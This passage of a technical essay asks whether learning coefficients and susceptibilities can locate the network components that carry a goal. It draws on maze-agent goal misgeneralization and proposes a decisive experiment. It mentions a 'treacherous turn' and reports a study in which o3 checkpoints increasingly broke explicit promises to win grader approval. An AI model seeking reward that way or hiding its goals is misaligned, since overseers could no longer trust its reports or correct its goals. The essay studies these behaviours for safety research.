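| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | Rose for nesting models, hardly changed for counting models |
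| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | Fell for all models, most for nesting models |

Both data shifts moved the models in the predicted direction, and with the first, all 100 models learned to count. The coefficients changed as planned only in the first case. In the second, the new data were meant to make the counting solution more complex but instead made the nesting solution simpler. The researchers suggest that their changes were too large for a linear approximation, which is likely, as they had removed about two-thirds of the negative examples.

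The outcome also has a simpler explanation. In an almost nested sequence, the nesting fails only at the end, so comparing totals is the easiest way for a model to get the answer right. In an almost equal sequence, the totals are close but the nesting fails early, which favors checking the order. This explanation predicts both results without any learning coefficient, though the susceptibilities were still useful for finding these sequences among 1,024 random ones. The experiment used whole models, so it doesn't show which parts of a network carry either rule.

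### Physical systems

In a network trained on a physical simulation, the design sometimes partly determines where a skill resides, whereas in a language model researchers have to discover this after training. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with about 433,000 weights to predict how 64 particles in a box move over a short interval. Only the attention heads pass information between particles, so the network has to use them to work out collisions.

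The researchers shifted the data toward collisions without a ready-made collision dataset. They multiplied the probability of each state by exp(h·ψ), where ψ is the total force of all collisions in the state, so a slightly positive h favours states with more collisions. They then measured the susceptibility with only the weights of the heads free to move. It was positive early in training and turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles dropped sharply. The susceptibility with all weights free stayed flat and did not show this change.

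This is a fair but easy test, with a partly known answer. The researchers moved all the heads together, so the result does not show whether the method can pick out one head among 32. They also report no measurement restricted to the MLPs, so it is unclear whether the sign change is specific to the heads.

In a second system, they used susceptibilities to choose training data and compared them with less compute-intensive measures, a control missing from *Patterning*. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to generate grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Based on the susceptibility, limited to squares that had to be occupied for a path to exist, they expected sparser grids to teach this best. Models trained on a sparser mix learned faster, and those trained on a denser mix learned more slowly. The loss and the size of its gradient did not give this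 ordering. The alignment between two gradients came close, although it changed sign twice while the model was learning the task.

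## Could the measurement single out the parts that carry a goal?

Proponents of the learning coefficient hope to use it for more than finding skills such as induction or closing brackets. Jesse Hoogland told Filan that he hopes someday to answer questions such as whether a model is planning a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) make a more immediate proposal for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They suggest that the coefficients of single layers may reveal structure that the network's behaviour does not.

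The main reason for doubt, given by Ji and colleagues, is that measurements of the loss geometry "cannot by themselves say which computation a change in geometry reflects". This is a bigger problem for goals than for skills, because two networks can have the same skills and use them for different ends.

### What it would mean for a part to carry a goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing it near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the networks often went to the corner anyway. A network needs the skill of getting through the maze whether its goal is the corner or the cheese.

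A component is goal-relevant if changing its weights alone can make the network go to a different destination about as competently as before. Changing a skill component makes the network worse at reaching any destination. The new destination must also be a different kind of thing, such as the corner instead of the cheese, because a network that gets the cheese's position wrong also ends up in the wrong place.

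Behaviour alone often does not show which goal a network has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may miss a target because it lacks the ability, not because it has another goal. An agent with the wrong goal may also behave as intended when doing so happens to serve that goal.

The case for using the coefficient rests on four premises:

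1. The goal depends on weights that one can identify.
2. Some data separate the goal from the skill.
3. Acquiring or changing a goal changes how tightly the data constrain those weights.
4. The estimates are accurate enough to show the change.

If all four held, researchers could estimate each component's coefficient at successive checkpoints and see where and when the goal formed.

### Whether goals sit in identifiable weights

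Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's networks, which has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through the network, they found that eleven of 128 channels track the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid over the maze. Raising a single activation in one of the eleven often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The team also replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

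Editing channels connected with the goal can therefore redirect the agent. But moving the real cheese redirected it more strongly than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese. Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations redundant and distributed. The channels may also be closer to perception than to a goal, because subtracting the activations that the cheese adds often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A learning coefficient describes weights, but these experiments studied activations, which differ from maze to maze, so they do not show which weights make the cheese attractive.

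The network may not have a single goal. It goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Mini and colleagues predicted which it would do with 82% accuracy from a few distances in the maze, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

The best evidence about weights comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the network's planning method directly from its convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels start short stretches of a plan next to boxes and targets. Others extend these stretches square by square until they meet, and a third set chooses between competing paths. When the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved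 a 40-by-40 level. This edit improved the network's skill without changing its goal, as one would expect if the two were separable.

The separation is incomplete, though. The same kernels start plans at boxes and at targets, so no kernel is responsible for the targets alone. The training reward also included a small penalty for every step, and the network tends to take short paths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of the penalty in the activations that act as the plan's value. The network takes the shorter path because the extension kernels finish it first. One of its goals, a short solution, therefore comes from the weights that supply its planning skill. A direct test of the premise would be to edit the kernels that respond to targets and see whether the agent then pushes boxes competently to another kind of square.

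In a language model, the goal may come from the prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 64-layer coding model a list of small programming tasks to carry out in order. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next task before the model starts on it. Copying this output from a Python program into a C++ one made the model carry out the same task in C++ up to 96% of the time, as judged by another language model. In their account, the model keeps to the task over many tokens by repeatedly rereading the prompt, comparing the task with the code written so far, and doing what remains.

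If that is right, the weights of these heads are the same whatever the task, and no measurement of weights could show which goal the model currently has. It could at most find the parts that let the model take up goals. Even this would be hard one head at a time. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model did almost as well, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250.

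A lasting disposition, such as a tendency to seek reward whatever the prompt asks, has to come from the weights, but it may not be confined to a few of them.

### Data that separate the goal from the skill

Ordinary training data are often unsuitable for this measurement, because the intended goal and a substitute lead to the same behavior on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, training that comes close to the highest average reward can still produce an agent with the substitute goal. The usual remedy is to construct situations that distinguish the goals, which in the maze only requires moving the cheese.

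That case is easy because the researchers already know both candidate goals. Arghal and colleagues found a less obvious candidate. They had a language model with 20 billion weights move through grids to a goal square, and in some grids they left a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one went past a useless key. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs.

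In the grids with two equal paths, a coefficient computed from the reward also could not detect an attraction to keys. Taking the path with the key does not lower the reward, so an agent drawn to keys earns as much as one that is indifferent to them. A coefficient computed from the change in the agent's own action probabilities would at least depend on which path the agent chooses.

When the two goals lead to different behaviour on the data, observing the agent already shows which goal it has. The coefficient would be useful for finding the responsible weights, or for detecting the difference on data where both goals lead to the same behaviour.

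### Two weights and two goals

A network with two weights shows how the coefficient can miss a goal entirely. Weight a pulls the agent towards the corner, weight b pulls it towards the cheese, and the ideal total pull is 1. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so the two pulls add up and the loss is

(a + b − 1)²

The networks (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, but the first goes to the corner and the second goes to the cheese. The loss has the same shape as (u + v)² in the earlier example, so each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2 in both networks.

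Now suppose we move the cheese so that it and the corner lie in perpendicular directions from the agent. A cheese-seeker should have no pull towards the corner and a pull of 1 towards the cheese, so the loss is a² + (b − 1)². The network (0, 1) is at the minimum, and each of its weights again has a coefficient of 1/2. The network (1, 0) has a loss of 2, which falls if a decreases or b increases, so it is not at a minimum and the coefficient is undefined there.

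An estimator would still return a value, about −12 for each weight with exact sampling at the settings of Wang and colleagues (nβ = 30, tether 200). This distinguishes the two networks, but so does the loss, which is 2 for one and 0 for the other and needs no sampling. One could instead use the loss of a corner-seeker, (a − 1)² + b², which has a minimum at (1, 0). Both weights would then have a coefficient of 1/2 again, and choosing that loss requires knowing the goal in advance.

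Measuring the change in the network's own behaviour avoids the problem of the minimum, but it also removes the difference between networks. On the separating mazes the change is (a − a\*)² + (b − b\*)², where a\* and b\* are the trained values, and this has the same shape around every network.

| Measurement | Network (1, 0), corner | Network (0, 1), cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a and b, training loss | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
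| Coefficients, own behaviour on separating mazes | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Coefficients, cheese-seeking loss on separating mazes | No minimum | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Rise in training loss when a or b is set to zero | 1 for a, 0 for b | 0 for a, 1 for b |

Ablation distinguishes the networks even on the training mazes, because it measures how much each weight contributes. The coefficient instead depends on the effect of changing a weight slightly, so a weight at 0 matters as much as a weight at 1.

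### A component with many weights can show whether it is used

A proponent could reply that real components have thousands of weights, which multiply each other. To model this, we can replace each pull with a small component that has a column of two weights, u, and a row of two weights, v. Their product is a 2-by-2 matrix of rank one, which determines how the component moves the agent. We freeze the rest of the network and use the squared error in this matrix as the loss.

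If the component is in use, the product is not zero. Doubling u and halving v leaves it unchanged, so the data constrain three of the four directions and the coefficient is 3/2. If the component is unused, the product must stay at zero. When u is zero and v is not, the two weights of u are constrained and v can vary freely, so the coefficient is 1. When both are zero, the loss is (u₁² + u₂²)(v₁² + v₂²). The volume law then has a logarithmic factor, but the exponent is still 1.

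| State of the component | Exact coefficient | Estimate at nβ = 30, tether 200 |
|---|---|---|
| In use, u and v of length 1 | 3/2 | 0.42 |
| Unused, u zero, v of length 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Unused, both zero | 1 | 0.003 |

The estimates, which assume exact sampling, separate used from unused components more clearly than the exact values do, because they also depend on steepness. If two networks each had one such component for the corner and one for the cheese, the corner component would now have the higher coefficient on the training mazes in one network, and the cheese component would have the higher coefficient in the other.

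But someone has to know which component does what. A used component has a coefficient of 3/2 whatever nonzero rank-one matrix it computes, so a component that sends the agent to the corner has the same coefficient as one that sends it to the cheese. If training turned one into the other without passing through zero, the exact coefficient would never change. The coefficient can indicate that a component is in use, but not what it is used for.

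Some goals may still be more complex to represent than others, which is the theoretical reason to expect the coefficient to differ between them. Elliott and colleagues argue that training can favour a simpler policy over a better one, and that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example. In their maze experiments, the whole network's estimated coefficient averaged 126 while the agent headed for one corner and collected any cheese on the way, and 329 once it went straight to the cheese.

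The increase fits the argument, but it doesn't separate the goal from the skill needed to reach it. An agent heading for a fixed corner only has to move in two directions, while an agent that must reach cheese anywhere has to compare its position with the cheese's and move in all four. Two goals that take equal skill, such as walking to a cheese and walking to a coin, would be a fairer test, and the argument from simplicity gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

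### Whether the estimates could show it

A goal's effect on a component's estimate might be very small compared with the effect of everything else the component's weights do. In the example above, the estimate rises by about 0.4 when a direction goes from unused to used, while most heads in the two-layer language model ended training with estimates between 20 and 50. A goal that used one such direction would change the estimate for one of these heads by at most 2%, and it would have to use dozens of directions to be noticeable.

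Elliott and colleagues averaged their whole-network estimates over 25 training runs, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. Part of this spread reflects real differences between networks, so comparing checkpoints within one run should be easier. But each estimate took five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 mazes per step, or 144 million mazes. Repeating that for each of the network's 15 convolution layers at many checkpoints would take a lot of computation for a small maze.

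Rewards also add a difficulty that language models don't have. Regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's reward, has an upper limit, so it gives little further information once sampling has badly damaged the agent.

Finally, a pull towards the corner might strengthen without constraining any new directions, as the components of Pythia-1B's bracket circuit mostly did. A count of constrained directions would then stay the same.

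### Groups, changed rewards and behavioural tests

The proponent could measure groups of components, which makes sense if goals are as redundant as the maze network and the coding model suggest. In the two-weight network, the joint coefficient of a and b is 1/2 on the training mazes and 1 on the separating mazes, where it is measured against the network's own behaviour. The increase shows that the two pulls can replace each other on the training mazes but not on the separating mazes, so the training data leave something undetermined. This would be a useful warning, and it doesn't require knowing the network's goal. But the coefficients are the same for both networks, so they don't show how each network settled what training left open.

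Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring susceptibilities to a small change in the reward or the starting positions. In the two-weight network, one can compute them by hand for a change that mixes a small amount of the cheese-seeking loss on separating mazes into the training loss. If only a moves, the training loss rises by the square of its displacement. At (1, 0), the difference between the two losses is linear in a. A square and a linear function have zero covariance when the displacements are symmetric, so the susceptibility for a is zero. It is also zero for b, and for both weights at (0, 1). Allowing both weights to move in the second set of draws adds a correction smaller than 0.00001, identical in all four cases.

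A different observable, such as the average value of a weight under sampling, does reveal the goal. At (1, 0) the mixed loss makes weight a drift down and weight b drift up, while at (0, 1) neither moves. However, a single gradient of the cheese-seeking loss contains the same information. In larger networks the loss isn't symmetric around the trained weights, so susceptibilities need not be zero. It is an open question whether they can separate two goals, as they separated the induction heads from the multigram heads.

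A third possibility is to identify the goal with a behavioural test and use the coefficient only to locate it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for models that may be aiming at the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task, and another copy on invented documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

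They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so something much like a goal changed between the two checkpoints, in a model far larger than a maze agent. The method also gave the expected results on models that the researchers had trained to pursue known targets.

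One could estimate coefficients at the same checkpoints and look for components that change along with the gap. But such a match could reflect a trend across the whole model, as it largely did in the bracket study. Højmark and colleagues' design offers two controls. First, on coding tests they ran the same comparison for pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, such as users and developers, and the gap changed little. A component that changes only with the grader gap is a better candidate than one that changes with general progress. Second, the two copies differ in their beliefs about the grader but presumably not in how much they care about its approval. A component that carries the goal should therefore differ between the early and late checkpoints but hardly at all between the copies.

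In this arrangement, the behavioural test provides information about the goal that the coefficient does not. The coefficient would still have to locate the components better than measures that need less compute, such as ablation or the gain Fisher.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive test needs networks in which researchers have identified the parts that carry the goal, using a method that does not involve the coefficient. Small maze-solving agents would do, with reaching a cheese and reaching a coin as equally difficult goals.

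1. Train one network to walk to either object in random mazes, with an extra input that names the object. In some mazes, put both objects on the same square.
2. Branch from this checkpoint in four ways, with twenty runs of each. In two branches, blank out the extra input and reward only the cheese or only the coin, so that the network has to acquire a fixed goal. In the third, keep the input and train on larger mazes, which should change the skill. In the fourth, continue as before.
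3. Swap the weights of one component at a time between cheese networks and coin networks, and test the hybrids on mazes with the objects far apart. If a swap sends the agent to the other object by an equally short path, the component carries the goal. Repeat this with small groups.
4. Without using the results of the swaps, estimate each component's coefficient throughout the branches, on mazes where both objects share a square. Measure the change in the network's own behaviour and discard draws that alter it too much.
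5. On the same mazes, compute the Fisher trace, the gain Fisher, the effect of ablation, and the distance each component's weights have moved since the branch.

Every branch starts from the same network, which keeps the components aligned so that swapping them makes sense. Cheese and coin networks should behave alike in the mazes with a shared square, so any difference in the coefficient there would not show up in their behaviour. The researchers should tune the estimator on half of the runs and score it on the rest.

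For the method to succeed, the coefficients of the components found by swapping would have to change more when the network acquires a fixed goal than they do in the branches with larger mazes or unchanged training. They would also have to change more than the coefficients of other components. A stronger success would be to tell cheese networks from coin networks by their coefficients alone, but the rank-one example suggests that this will fail.

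The strongest evidence against the method would be a component that reliably switches the agent from cheese to coin when swapped, but whose coefficient changes no more than it does under the training for larger mazes. The measurement would then have missed a goal in known weights, even with data that separate that goal from the alternative. If swapping any single component or small group failed to switch the destination, the premise that goals have a location would be at fault, and the experiment would not test the coefficient. If the coefficient found the right components but the distance their weights had moved found them equally well, there would be little reason to do the sampling that the coefficient requires.
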